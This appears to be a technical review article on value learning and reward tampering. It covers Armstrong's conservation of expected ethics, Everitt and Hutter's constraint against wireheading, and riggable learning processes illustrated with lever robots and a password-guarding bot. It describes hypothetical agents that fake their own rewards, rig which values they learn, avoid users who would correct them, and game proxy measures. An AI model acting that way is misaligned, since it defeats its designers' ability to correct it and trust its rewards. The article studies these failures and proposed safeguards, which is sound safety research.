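Armstrong claims that equations 1 and 3 together "seem sufficient" to define an agent that is immune to *motivated value selection*, his term for manipulating how one learns values. Such an agent judges its future actions by its future values, and it "doesn't fear to learn" about values, facts or mixtures of the two. A footnote clarifies that the agent won't choose to avoid learning if it doesn't have to give anything up to learn.

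The footnote's claim follows if asking doesn't change the facts and the candidate utility functions don't themselves reward or penalise asking. Suppose the agent has a plan it could follow without asking, such as making three of whichever option is easy. Under equation 3, for each way the facts might turn out, every utility function has the same average probability whether or not the agent asks, so the plan has the same expected utility either way. An agent that asks can still follow that plan, and will switch only if the answer makes another plan look better, so asking can't lower its expected utility. Equation 2 isn't enough for this argument, because what the plan produces depends on the facts.

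This follows the pattern of a well-known result by I. J. Good, who showed in 1967 that free information can't lower the expected utility of an agent deciding under uncertainty. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart for an agent that pauses to clarify its values. They illustrate it with an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange and see only two possibilities, sharing it or fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so "sharing" covers one arrangement that suits both and another that suits neither.

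London and Mohseni assume that an agent satisfies a form of Desire Reflection when it thinks an act over, so that its present valuation of the act equals its expected later valuation. They also assume that deciding to think isn't itself evidence about anything. Under these assumptions, thinking has positive expected value as long as the agent is uncertain what it will find. Thinking lets it choose the best of the different things an act might amount to, instead of having to accept their average.

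Both versions of the cake-or-death agent violate the first assumption. In the version with the predictable answer, the agent rates three deaths at 1.5 and knows that it will rate them at 0 if it asks. In the mixed version, it rates "make three of whichever is easy" at 1.5 and knows that this rating will drop to 0 once it hears from the source. Equation 2 doesn't capture the second drop because it includes only the probabilities of the utility functions, not the value of plans. Armstrong's formal definition of the problem does cover that drop, because he says the problem can arise whenever an agent's current rating of an action, given some fact, differs from the rating it expects to give later.

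An agent that obeys equations 1 and 3 seeks information about its values only to make better decisions. If it couldn't affect the world, it would be indifferent to whether its values changed. Armstrong thought designers might want an agent that was more eager to learn, at least at first. But adding a reward for learning would again give the agent a reason to avoid some information. For example, it might avoid a person who was about to contradict its earlier teachers, because that would make it "unlearn" some of its values. Armstrong argued that designers who started from equations 1 and 3 could at least estimate the effect of such a reward precisely and decide whether it was worth having.

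Armstrong also claims that the agent can't expect to benefit from manipulating its own values. This claim is stronger than the one about avoiding lessons and doesn't follow from the same argument. The evenly split agent that could bake one cake or kill three people expected a utility of 1.5 without an answer and 2 with one, so it gains from an answer even if the answer is arbitrary. In 2016, Armstrong pointed out that an agent could satisfy conservation of expected ethics while building a robot that rewires people at random to answer one way or the other.

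### Doubts about building one

Armstrong's doubts in 2015 were mostly practical. He wrote that it wasn't clear how to design an agent that satisfies equation 3. One idea was to start with initial probabilities for the value claims and the factual statements, then adjust them until the required equalities held. He didn't know whether this could work in general, or whether outliers and extreme values would disrupt it. He also suspected that the equation was too strong to be useful and might need to cover fewer facts.

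The suspicion was right, at least if "any fact" includes facts about what the agent does. Let h be the statement "either I ask the programmer or cake is correct". If the agent doesn't ask, h is true only if cake is correct, so the probability of cake given h is 1. If it does ask, h is true regardless and carries no information about cake, so the expected probability stays at 0.5. Equation 3 requires these two probabilities to be equal. An agent could construct a similar statement for any utility function it was unsure about, so the equation, read literally, permits no uncertainty about values.

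Armstrong's post on the overheard remark had avoided this difficulty by proposing conservation for every logical combination of value claims and outside events, provided the events are independent of the actions being compared. "Cake is easy" qualifies, since asking the programmer doesn't make cakes easier to bake, but "Either I ask or cake is correct" doesn't, because its truth can depend on whether the agent asks. The restriction removes the problem, though the designers would need to know which facts the agent's actions can affect.

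The 2015 paper turns instead to an agent that is merely indifferent to changes in its values, an approach Armstrong had introduced in *Proper value learning through indifference*. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) stays closer to equation 2. It defines a class of "expected ethics preserving" actions, using a condition that it relates to Armstrong's.

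## The condition used as a limit on an agent's actions, 2016

Armstrong's equation 2 describes how an agent's values should behave. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter used a version of it to limit an agent's actions. The agent must reject any action that would change, on average, what it believes about its values. Everitt and Hutter proved that such an agent gains nothing by tampering with its evidence.

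### Wireheading

The problem arises in *reinforcement learning*, in which designers train an agent by sending it a numerical reward, which it tries to maximise. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program can raise its reward only by winning, but a much more intelligent one could alter its sensors to always register 1 and ignore the board. This is called *wireheading*, after 1950s experiments in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains.

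Hibbard had proposed agents that value states of the world instead of reward. A chess agent of this kind values reaching a winning position, so a false report of one is worth nothing to it. Everitt and Hutter compare Hibbard's agent with a reinforcement learner using the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine, which gives its users pleasant delusions. The reinforcement learner would enter the machine, but Hibbard's agent would not. However, someone has to write the utility function for Hibbard's agent by hand, in terms of the agent's internal representation of the world, which may be unreadable if the agent is a neural network.

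Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that people could control with rewards but that wouldn't wirehead. In their scheme, *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function.

### Two sets of beliefs

The agent takes one action, a, which leads to a state of the world, s. The state includes the position on the board and the condition of the agent's sensors. A referee who knows the true utility function issues the *true reward*, which is the state's utility. The agent sees only the *observed reward*, r. A *self-delusion function*, d, turns the true reward into the observed reward. It leaves every reward unchanged if the sensors work, and turns every reward into 1 if the agent has set them to always report 1.

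The agent has two sets of probabilities. The first, B, contains its forecasts. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. An agent that knows its sensors are stuck at 1 forecasts a reward of 1 with certainty.

The second set, C, contains its opinions about utility functions. C(u) is its prior probability that u is the true one. Each utility function gives every state a definite reward, so these opinions also imply a probability for each *true* reward:

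C(r | s) = the sum of C(u) over every u for which u(s) = r

When the agent observes reward r in state s, it rules out every utility function that would have given a different reward and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. The result is C(u | s, r). This update treats the observed reward as the true one.

It values an action as follows:

V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) × Σ_r B(r | s) × Σ_u C(u | s, r) × u(s)

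Like Armstrong's equation 1, this rates each outcome by the values the agent will have when it gets there, but it does not prevent wireheading. After the agent observes r, every utility function it still considers possible gives the state a value of r, so the last sum is r. V(a) is therefore the expected observed reward, which is what an ordinary reinforcement learner maximises. Treating the reward as evidence does not change what the agent does if it can choose its evidence.

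### The constraint

If the sensors work, B and C should agree about rewards, because the reward the agent will observe is the true one. Everitt and Hutter assume that the designers have ensured this agreement. If the sensors are stuck at 1, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it a lower probability unless every utility function rates the state at 1. Disagreement between B and C is therefore a sign of tampering, which the agent can detect without knowing anything about how its sensors work.

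An action is *consistency preserving* if, for every state s that it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The constrained agent chooses whichever of these actions has the highest V(a). An action is *expected ethics preserving* if, for every state s that it might lead to and every utility function u,

Σ_r B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = C(u)

This is slightly stronger than Armstrong's equation 2, because the condition on the average has to hold in each possible state, not just across all of them. As under equation 2, the agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare it to someone who looks for milk in a fridge and learns from what they see, not from deciding to look. A self-deluding agent is like someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk up to their eyes.

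Every consistency-preserving action is also expected ethics preserving:

1. Σ_r B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = Σ_r C(r | s) × C(u | s, r)
2. = Σ_r C(u and r | s)
3. = C(u)

Line 1 replaces B with C, which the constraint allows. Line 2 uses the definition of conditional probability. Line 3 sums over all possible rewards, and relies on the assumption that the state alone, without a reward, is no evidence about which utility function is true.

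This is nearly the same as the proof of conservation of expected evidence. An ordinary Bayesian doesn't need a constraint to go from the first line to the second, because it uses the same probabilities to forecast evidence and to interpret it. Everitt and Hutter's agent forecasts with B and interprets with C, so the proof works only for actions on which B and C agree.

The converse is also true here, although they don't mention it. For any u, the sum in line 1 has only one nonzero term, the one for the reward r that u gives to state s. That term is B(r | s) × C(u) / C(r | s), which equals C(u) only if B(r | s) = C(r | s). The two definitions therefore allow the same actions.

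The main theorem follows by regrouping the formula for V(a):

V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) × Σ_u [Σ_r B(r | s) × C(u | s, r)] × u(s) = Σ_s B(s | a) × Σ_u C(u) × u(s)

The expression in square brackets must equal C(u), and replacing it with C(u) removes the observed reward from the formula. The agent then rates each allowed action by the states it leads to, using its current beliefs about the utility functions, so faking a reward can't make an action look better.

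An agent built only to maximise the final formula would never learn anything if C(u) stayed the same forever. If the designers updated C(u) after every reward, the agent would have an incentive to prevent the next update to protect its current goal, like the system Soares described. The constrained agent has no such incentive, because it rates its actions by the values it will have after learning.

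### A chess player that prefers to lose

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess agent that can either keep the position neutral or lose, and can also set its sensors however it likes. Both possible utility functions assign 0 to the neutral position, but u₁ assigns −1 to a loss and u₂ assigns +1. The true function is u₁, which the agent considers more likely, with C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3.

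Without the constraint, an agent that loses on purpose and fixes its sensors at +1 will observe a reward of +1 in a lost position. Only u₂ gives that reward, so the agent will become certain that u₂ is true, and under u₂ the loss is worth 1. Keeping the position neutral is worth 0, so the agent loses and deludes itself. Like the child who asks its mother, it picks the evidence that leads to the more easily satisfied values.

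The constraint rules this out. In a lost position, C gives +1 a probability of 1/3, but B gives it a probability of 1 if the sensors are fixed at +1. The agent may still lose with its sensors working, but losing this way is worth only 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent keeps playing.

The table compares four of its options, including one in which the sensors report +1 as −1 and −1 as +1.

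| Action | Probability of observing +1, 0 and −1, according to B | The same, according to C | Allowed? | Value without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, sensors working | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, sensors working | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensors stuck at +1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | No | 1 |
| Lose, sensors swapping +1 and −1 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | No | 1/3 |

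### Delusions that pass the test

Everitt and Hutter write that the swap and sensors stuck at 0 are both consistency preserving in this example. By their definition, this is true only for the neutral position, where the true reward is 0 and both kinds of faulty sensor report it correctly. In the lost position, sensors stuck at 0 do not meet the definition because neither utility function assigns 0 to a loss. The swap does not meet it because it exchanges the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

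But the swap would pass if the agent considered the two utility functions equally likely. Rewards of +1 and −1 would then each have a probability of 1/2 whether or not the sensors swapped them, so B and C would agree. Suppose u₁ is true and the agent loses while its sensors are swapping the rewards. The referee issues −1, but the agent observes +1 and becomes certain that it is supposed to lose. If u₂ were true, it would become equally certain of u₁. The agent is sure to settle on the wrong utility function, yet its expected probability for each remains 1/2.

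The theorem still holds in this case. Losing is worth 0 to the agent with or without the swap, so it has no motive either to tamper with its sensors or to leave them alone. Everitt and Hutter therefore add an assumption that the sensors will keep working unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. They argue that interfering would usually take effort that the agent could spend on something more useful. They also expect the agent to prefer more informative evidence, and tampering with a signal can never make it more informative. The second argument doesn't help with the swap, which reverses the signal's meaning but leaves it as informative as before.

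The same assumption has to justify the agent's treating the observed reward as the true one. The argument is that the constraint removes the motive for self-delusion, so the sensors will keep working and the agent can trust what it observes. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule out a software fault or an outsider tampering with the sensors, either of which would invalidate this argument.

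### The toy experiment

They also tested the constraint in a small simulation with 20 states, made by combining five conditions of the world with four conditions of the sensors. The sensors could work properly, reverse the sign of every reward, always report −3, or always report 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten possible utility functions, with simpler ones more probable at the start. The agent could move directly to any state.

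An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensors reported 3. The constrained agent chose from the actions that passed the test, and under most settings these led only to states with working sensors. Even the sign-reversing sensors usually failed the test, because the starting probabilities weren't symmetric. This fits the chess example, where the swap passes only when the two utility functions are equally likely.

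The experiment confirms that the algebra works but is not a hard test of the proposal. Everitt and Hutter calculated the agent's forecasts from the actual behaviour of the sensors in each state, so the agent always knew what readings a faulty sensor would give. A real agent would have to learn this, and if its forecasts were wrong, a deluded state could meet the condition or a sound one could fail it.

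### What the designers must still supply

The constraint's main attraction is that designers don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading or inspect the agent's internal state to find out whether it believes its sensors are faulty. They do need to make B and C agree whenever the sensors work, and Everitt and Hutter consider two ways of doing this.

One approach is to start from B. The designers put the agent in a few situations where they are certain the sensors work, and record its forecasts. Each forecast gives an equation that the unknown prior probabilities C(u) must satisfy, and the designers can solve for them once they have enough equations. In the chess example, the lost position would be enough. If the agent forecasts −1 with probability 2/3, then C(u₁) must be 2/3. The neutral position would be useless because both functions give it the same reward. In the experiment,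 two well-chosen states were enough to recover the probabilities of all ten utility functions.

This method requires a finite list of utility functions and a prior that fits the agent's forecasts. Everitt and Hutter don't know what would happen if no prior fitted exactly, or how much error their theorem can tolerate. This seems a serious gap, since a test requiring exact equality would then reject ordinary actions along with deluded ones, and might leave the agent with no permitted actions.

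The other way is to start from C and work out what B should be, which would require the designers to specify how the sensors distort the reward in every state. But if they could do that, they could tell the agent to maximise the true reward directly and wouldn't need the constraint.

Another difficulty is that the list of utility functions might include one that rates each state by whatever the sensors report. The agent could never find evidence against this function, because the function agrees with every observation, true or false. If it had a high enough prior probability, the agent would have an incentive to interfere with its sensors in any way the test allowed. The designers could exclude all functions that depend on the condition of the sensors, but they would then have to identify the sensors within the agent's representation of the world, which the constraint was supposed to make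 unnecessary. Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest using functions that add up the value of many small parts of the state, so that the sensors contribute very little to the total.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences of actions and agents that learn from human behaviour or advice for later work.

### The proposal after 2016

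Everitt's next paper on the subject, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), dropped the assumption that sensors work unless the agent interferes. It gave the example of a household robot that accidentally short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and so receives the maximum reward there. Everitt and his colleagues asked how well any agent could cope with such faults if numerical rewards were its only evidence. They measured this by *regret*, the amount of true reward an agent misses by not knowing from the start which world it is in.

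They proved that if every kind of fault is possible, even the best agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any world then has a mirror image in which a true reward of x becomes 1 − x, and the sensors distort it so that the agent observes exactly what it would have observed in the original. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. The mirror image resembles the swap of +1 and −1 in the chess example, except that the fault is there from the start and the agent didn't cause it.

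Everitt and colleagues also proved that limiting the number of faulty states may not help. Even a Bayesian agent that tries to work out the true reward and maximise it can do almost as badly as possible. They recommended giving agents *decoupled* data, meaning evidence about situations other than the one the agent is in. If the robot can learn about showers while it is in the kitchen, from a story or from watching a person, it can check what its sensor reports in the shower. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) repeats this recommendation when discussing agents that corrupt their own reward learning. It cites Armstrong's 2015 paper for the problem but doesn't mention the 2016 constraint as a solution.

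The constraint reappeared a month later, in a form that covers many steps. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, consider an agent with a separate component, the *reward predictor*, that learns a reward function from data that people provide. The predictor may be easier to deceive than the agent. For example, it might treat all its data as reliable, while the agent knows how to forge some. The agent may adopt a policy only if, for every reward function, the agent's expectation of the predictor's future belief under that policy equals the predictor's current belief. Everitt and Hutter call this a *corruption test*. The agent's own beliefs take the place of B, and the predictor's beliefs take the place of C.

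Everitt and Hutter prove that a strict form of the test removes any *direct* incentive to corrupt the data. If two policies lead to the same actions and observations and differ only in the data that reaches the predictor, the agent has no preference between them. The agent may still have an *indirect* incentive, where it corrupts the data as a side effect of pursuing another goal. The corrupted data might then cause the predictor to reward the same behaviour again. They rely on decoupled data to prevent this.

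They also point out that sometimes no policy passes the test. Suppose the programmer is going to say "cake" tomorrow whatever the agent does. The agent knows this, but the predictor still gives cake a probability of 0.5. Under every policy, the predictor's expected future probability for cake is 1, so the agent isn't allowed to do anything. They suggest comparing each policy with a default policy in such cases, instead of with the predictor's current belief. In this example, every policy would then pass.

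The corruption test is one of several designs in the report, which a 2019 paper on reward tampering superseded. Another design merges the agent and the predictor into a single Bayesian reasoner, so every policy passes the test by the law of total expectation. Everitt and Hutter were unsure which design would be easier to build, because the test makes a system more complicated and full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation. Their proof that the merged agent has no direct incentive to corrupt its data assumes that the agent's actions cannot affect which reward function is true.

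## Why Bayesian updating is not enough when actions shape the lesson, 2018

An agent can update its beliefs perfectly and still steer what it learns about its values if its actions help determine which values are correct. Armstrong worked through this problem in a series of posts in the first half of 2018, mostly using the example of a domestic robot that doesn't yet know whether its job is to cook or to wash.

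### The line of the proof that fails

Suppose first that the correct reward function is a hidden fact that nothing the agent does can alter. Let R be the claim that a particular reward function is correct, π the agent's policy and h a complete history. The probability that the agent expects to give R at the end, averaged over all the histories it might go through, is:

1. Σ_h P(h | π) × P(R | h, π)
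2. = Σ_h P(R and h | π)
3. = P(R | π)
4. = P(R)

Line 2 uses the definition of conditional probability, and line 3 uses the fact that exactly one complete history will occur. Only line 4 uses the assumption that R is beyond the agent's control. If the probability of R is the same under every policy, we can drop π. The agent then expects its final probability for R to equal its initial one, whichever policy it follows.

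Armstrong and colleagues give a version of this proof based on environments. Each environment fixes how probable each reward function is, and the agent's history is evidence only about which environment it is in. Under every policy, the agent's expected later probability for each environment equals its current one, so the expected probability of each reward function doesn't depend on the policy. This also holds partway through an episode. After any history, the expected probability of R following the agent's next action equals its current probability, so the estimate is a martingale whatever the agent does.

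Without the assumption, lines 1 to 3 still hold, because they are rules of probability. An agent committed to policy π expects its final probability for R to be P(R | π), and if it knows its own policy, a Bayesian agent should also start with that probability. As long as it keeps to π, its estimate is still a martingale. But the agent chooses its policy, and P(R | π) may be different for another policy.

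### A robot with two levers

Armstrong's robot appears in two posts from April 2018, *Reward function learning: the value function* and *Reward function learning: the learning process*. It starts in the middle of a small grid, with two uncooked pizzas one square to the north and a splatter of mud one square to the south. It cooks the pizzas or washes the mud as soon as it enters that square. A lever one square to the west makes washing the correct task, and a lever two squares to the east makes cooking the correct task. If the robot has used both, the more recent one counts. Walking into a wall ends the episode.

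The cooking function gives ½ for each pizza cooked, and the washing function gives ½ for each splatter washed. Both subtract 1/20 for every turn the robot remains active. If cooking were certainly correct, the robot would do best to go north and stop, scoring 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If washing were certainly correct, it would do best to go south and stop, scoring 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45.

Now consider three robots that each use one lever:

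- A robot whose policy is always to go left, to the washing lever, should give washing a probability of 1 from the start. It will still do so at the end.
- A robot that always goes right should start at 0 and stay there.
- A robot that goes left with probability 0.7 should start at 0.7. Its estimate will then rise to 1 with probability 0.7 or fall to 0 with probability 0.3, and the average is 0.7.

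All three policies conserve expected evidence, so nobody watching the robot follow one of them could find a fault in how it updates. But before it settles on a policy, the robot can choose among the three, and so choose its own starting probability.

An earlier post, *Rigged reward learning*, shows what an agent would gain from this by plotting the best score it could expect if it never learned anything more against the probability that a given reward function is correct. The cooking-and-washing robot's score is 0.95 when washing has probability 0 and 0.45 when washing has probability 1. At even odds it is 0.6, because the robot does best by doing both chores. A straight line between the two ends passes through 0.7 at even odds, so learning the answer without giving up any reward would raise an undecided robot's expected score by 0.1. The line also slopes down toward washing, which gives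 the robot a reason to make cooking correct. The graph must be straight and level for an agent to have no reason to learn or to rig the lesson.

### Bayesian or independent of the policy

The April posts consider two rules for how confident the robot should be about its task before it touches a lever. Under one, each task has a probability of ½ until the robot reaches a lever, whatever the robot plans to do. This rule is independent of the policy but isn't Bayesian, because a robot on its way to the cooking lever can predict that it will become certain its task is cooking, yet its estimate stays at ½.

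Under the other rule, cooking has a probability of 1 from the start if the robot's policy will take it to the cooking lever last, and 0 if the policy will take it to the washing lever last. Policies that randomise get values in between. This rule is Bayesian but depends on the policy.

No rule can be both Bayesian and independent of the policy while the levers determine the final answer. A Bayesian estimate must equal the expected final estimate, which is 1 under some policies and 0 under others, so it can't be the same for all policies. Armstrong calls a learning process *unriggable* if it has both properties. The 2020 paper rewrote this definition in terms of the expected reward function.

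The April posts use the first rule to show how a riggable process affects behaviour. The robot scores each plan by the reward function it will have at the end. Its best plan is to cook the pizzas, walk to the cooking lever and stop, which takes four active turns and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The walk to the lever earns nothing and serves only to "justify" having cooked. Stopping straight after cooking would score higher under either function (0.95 instead of 0.8 for cooking, and −0.05 instead of −0.2 for washing). But the robot rates that plan at only 0.45, because it would still give the two functions equal weight.

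Armstrong then removes the levers and puts the robot's owner in the eastern square. The owner already wants one of the two chores done, and the robot thinks each equally likely. If the robot enters the owner's square, the owner tells it which one, so its estimate changes from ½ to 0 or 1, as it did with the levers. This time the process is unriggable, because no route through the grid changes what the owner wants. The ½ reflects only the robot's uncertainty about which of two situations it is in.

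In Armstrong's account, the robot's best plan is now to visit the owner and then do the chore it is given. With the same rewards as before, this scores 0.75 for cooking and 0.25 for washing, an average of 0.5. That is better than cooking without asking, which averages 0.45. (It isn't quite the best plan, though. Neither function penalises an unwanted chore, so the robot could do both without asking and average 0.6. This doesn't affect whether the process is unriggable.)

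A real owner may not have a settled preference for the AI to discover. In the comments on the post, Armstrong pointed out that when an AI asks a person what they want, both the AI and the person learn about the person's preferences, and the person also forms new ones. He thought these three effects couldn't be cleanly separated. To the extent that the question creates the preference, the AI is shaping what it is supposed to learn.

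It can be hard to tell from a system's description whether its learning process can be rigged. In 2020, the researcher Rohin Shah argued that rigging can't be optimal in an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine both try to maximise a reward function that only the person knows. Because that function is fixed, a machine that plays optimally must conserve expected evidence about it. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* and the discussion below it, Armstrong agreed that nothing can be rigged if the machine's prior and updates concern things outside its influence. But he described a machine that has a prior and an updating rule without meeting this condition. It starts out evenly split between cake and death, then updates on whatever its programmer tells it. The process is "entirely riggable" because the machine may be able to influence the programmer's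 answer.

Shah also suggested that rigging comes from systems in which one part estimates the reward function, another part plans, and the planner has information that the estimator lacks. The lever robot with the fixed ½ is an example, since it plans to walk to the lever but its estimate doesn't account for that walk. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 agent had a similar split between the beliefs it used to forecast rewards and the beliefs it used to interpret them. Giving the estimator all of the planner's information would make the lever robot Bayesian, but the robot could still choose its lever.

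### Learning one step at a time

Rigging also breaks *Q-learning*, a standard method of training agents. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. After every step, it adjusts the estimate toward the reward the agent just received plus the estimated value of the best next action. This update requires the value of each reward at the time the agent receives it.

If the robot cooks the pizzas before pulling a lever, the probability that cooking is the correct task is still ½, so Q-learning credits the pizzas with 0.5. If the robot later pulls the cooking lever, the pizzas turn out to be worth 1, but Q-learning doesn't go back to correct the figure. The agent has to wait until the episode ends and judge its actions by the final total, as Monte Carlo methods do.

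The problem disappears when there is an owner. The table shows the score in both settings for the same plan, which is to cook the pizzas, walk to the eastern square, and stop.

| What is in the eastern square | Score using the final estimate | Score using the estimate at the time of each reward |
|---|---|---|
| The cooking lever | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The owner | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under the estimate at the time, the pizzas are worth 0.5 in both settings and the four turns subtract 0.2 from the score. Under the final estimate, the pizzas are certain to be worth 1 if the robot pulls the lever. If it asks the owner, they are equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, so the two scoring methods can give different results on a particular occasion but agree on average.

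Armstrong proves this in general in the appendix to his post on the learning process. For a reward function R and a future step i, let r be the reward R gives on that step, q_i the agent's probability for R just after that step, and q_end the agent's final probability for R.

1. E[q_end × r]
2. = E[ E[q_end | the history up to step i] × r ]
3. = E[q_i × r]

Line 2 holds because the history up to step i already determines r. Line 3 holds because the estimate is Bayesian, so its expected final value equals its value at step i. Summing over all steps and reward functions shows that the two methods give every future plan the same expected score.

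The two methods can value past rewards differently. The final-estimate method weights a past reward by the agent's expected final probability for R, which equals its present probability. The other method uses the probability the agent had when it earned the reward. Any difference is already fixed, so it can't affect which action is best now.

The proof uses only the Bayesian half of the definition, but Q-learning also needs the other half, which requires the estimate to be independent of the policy. Under the policy-dependent rule for the levers, the two scores agree for each policy, but cooking is worth 1 to a robot that will later go to the cooking lever and 0 to one that will go to the washing lever, so Q-learning has no single reward for cooking to learn from. If the estimate is also independent of the policy, each history has a definite reward, and maximising it is an ordinary reinforcement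 learning problem.

The companion post explores what happens if designers use the simpler scoring rules with levers anyway. If a robot counts every reward using its estimate at the time, its best plan is to walk east to make cooking correct, go back to cook the pizzas, walk west to make washing correct, and then wash the mud. After nine active turns it has scored 1 + 0.5 − 0.45 = 1.05, more than any robot with a fixed task could. Armstrong calls this agent "volatile". It is consistent, because it maximises an ordinary reward function, but hardly anyone would say it is learning its task.

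Another robot uses the final estimate but ignores rewards it has already earned. It plans to cook the pizzas and then pull the cooking lever, expecting 0.8. Once it has cooked and returned to the middle, the lever would affect only past rewards, so the robot has no reason to pull it. It may instead go west, make the washing function correct and wash the mud. Judged by that function, its whole day is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

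If this robot foresees its change of mind, it can protect itself by washing the mud first, so that its later self has no reason to go west. It then either goes north with cooking still unsettled or sets the cooking lever before it cooks. The second option scores 0.65, less than the 0.8 it could have scored by sticking to its original plan. With an unriggable process, the agent doesn't need to protect itself this way, because ignoring past rewards doesn't change its choices.

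### One more arrow

The robot's influence is obvious in these examples, but a designer may introduce it almost without noticing. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (May 2018), Armstrong describes a bot that guards a forum's private section. The bot earns a reward for admitting users who have a right to enter, and it checks for that right by asking for the password, "Fidelio".

At first the bot can only check what users type. Its designers then let it send users a message asking for the password. This may bring in more correct answers, but users who don't know the password still can't give it, so the bot has no influence over the fact it is checking. Finally, the designers let it send any message. Its best policy is now to tell every user the password and let them all in.

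Armstrong draws each version as a causal graph, with arrows running from causes to effects. The last version adds an arrow from the bot's action to what the user knows, which makes the process riggable. Suppose one user in ten knows the password. The probability that a given user knows it is 0.1 if the bot only asks, and 1 if the bot tells everyone. The bot's beliefs are accurate in both cases, since the users it has told do know the password.

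A commenter objected that the measure was at fault, because the designers wanted the bot to admit *authorised* users and knowing a password is a poor proxy for being authorised. The commenter called this a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it. The objection seems right, and it is compatible with Armstrong's explanation. The password was an adequate test while the bot couldn't give it away, and the new arrow made it a bad one.

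### Is Bayesian probability only for what one can't affect?

In 2018, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, made the broader claim that Bayesian probability suits only the parts of the world that an agent neither observes nor controls. He pictured the world as a network of causes and effects in which the agent is one node. The agent observes what lies upstream of it and controls what lies downstream. Everything else is "space-like separated" from it, a term from physics for events too far apart for either to affect the other. The usual case for Bayesian probability is that anyone who reasons differently could have predicted better in every possible world, but that argument assumes that the facts don't depend on what the agent believes.

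His example of a fact that depends on the agent is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." It is true if the agent gives it a probability below 1/2 and false otherwise. A reader gave a more everyday example, "I will go to the beach this evening," whose truth depends on what the speaker decides.

One critic rejected the claim entirely. The theorems behind Bayesian probability don't mention time, he wrote, and if an agent's beliefs affect the world, one can include the agent in the model. He added that most future events don't depend on anyone's beliefs, such as the date when the Sun will engulf the Earth. (Garrabrant's categories already allow for this, since an event the agent can't affect isn't downstream of it, however late it happens.)

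The lever robot example supports part of each position. The critic is right that one can model the robot and calculate the probability of washing under each policy without breaking any rule of probability. But the calculation gives a different answer for each policy, and the rules of probability don't determine which one the robot should adopt. Armstrong commented that Garrabrant's point about downstream facts was partly what he had been trying to show with rigging. Armstrong's version is narrower because the lever robot affects its task through its actions, whereas Garrabrant's sentence depends on belief alone.

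### Acting on the current estimate

*Why we want unbiased learning processes*, a post from February 2018, uses "biased" for what Armstrong later called riggable. In response, a reader suggested that agents might avoid the problem if they didn't look ahead to what they will value. Such an agent would choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function and update that estimate only after seeing the result.

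In one example, an agent can either give someone heroin or ask first. Its designers ensured that asking always scores 2 points more than acting without permission. If the agent gives the heroin, it will see the person's ecstasy and conclude that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking is worth 7. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will conclude that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. An agent that scores each action by the reward function it would learn from taking that action compares 5 for giving heroin with 1 for asking, so it gives the heroin.

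The proposal fixes this case. If the agent currently considers the two functions equally likely, giving heroin is worth (5 − 1) / 2 = 2 and asking is worth (7 + 1) / 2 = 4, so it asks. It would ask at any other odds too, since asking is 2 points better under either function. The reader concluded that an agent with a biased learning process could still be safe.

Armstrong replied that the current estimate also depends on the agent's actions. This doesn't quite answer the proposal, because the current estimate is already fixed when the agent chooses, so the agent gains nothing by trying to change it. But an action the agent takes for another reason could still distort the estimate, and the agent would then act on the distorted estimate.

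A more basic problem with the proposal is that the agent, like the sandwich drone, would see no point in asking about its values. It may also abandon its own plans. In the companion post, Armstrong moves the levers into the rooms with the pizzas and the mud, so that doing a chore also makes it the correct one. An undecided robot that uses its current estimate plans to do both chores, for an expected value of 0.6. After cooking, it is certain that cooking is correct, so it stops. Cooking alone is worth only 0.45 by its original estimate.

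Such an agent's response depends on whether it foresees the change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a small grid of rocks and diamonds to analyse the same proposal, which it traces to 2007 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent's programmed reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects it to favour diamonds, and the agent can also change it directly by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

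An agent that uses its current reward function but expects its later self to use a different one avoids the user and gathers rocks. If the agent instead plans as if its current function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user or to alter the function itself, and in the example it gathers diamonds as intended. This is the most promising form of the reader's proposal, but the guarantee requires that the reward function affect nothing except the agent's own choices. If others could inspect the function, for instance, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. The agent also has no reason to seek the user out.

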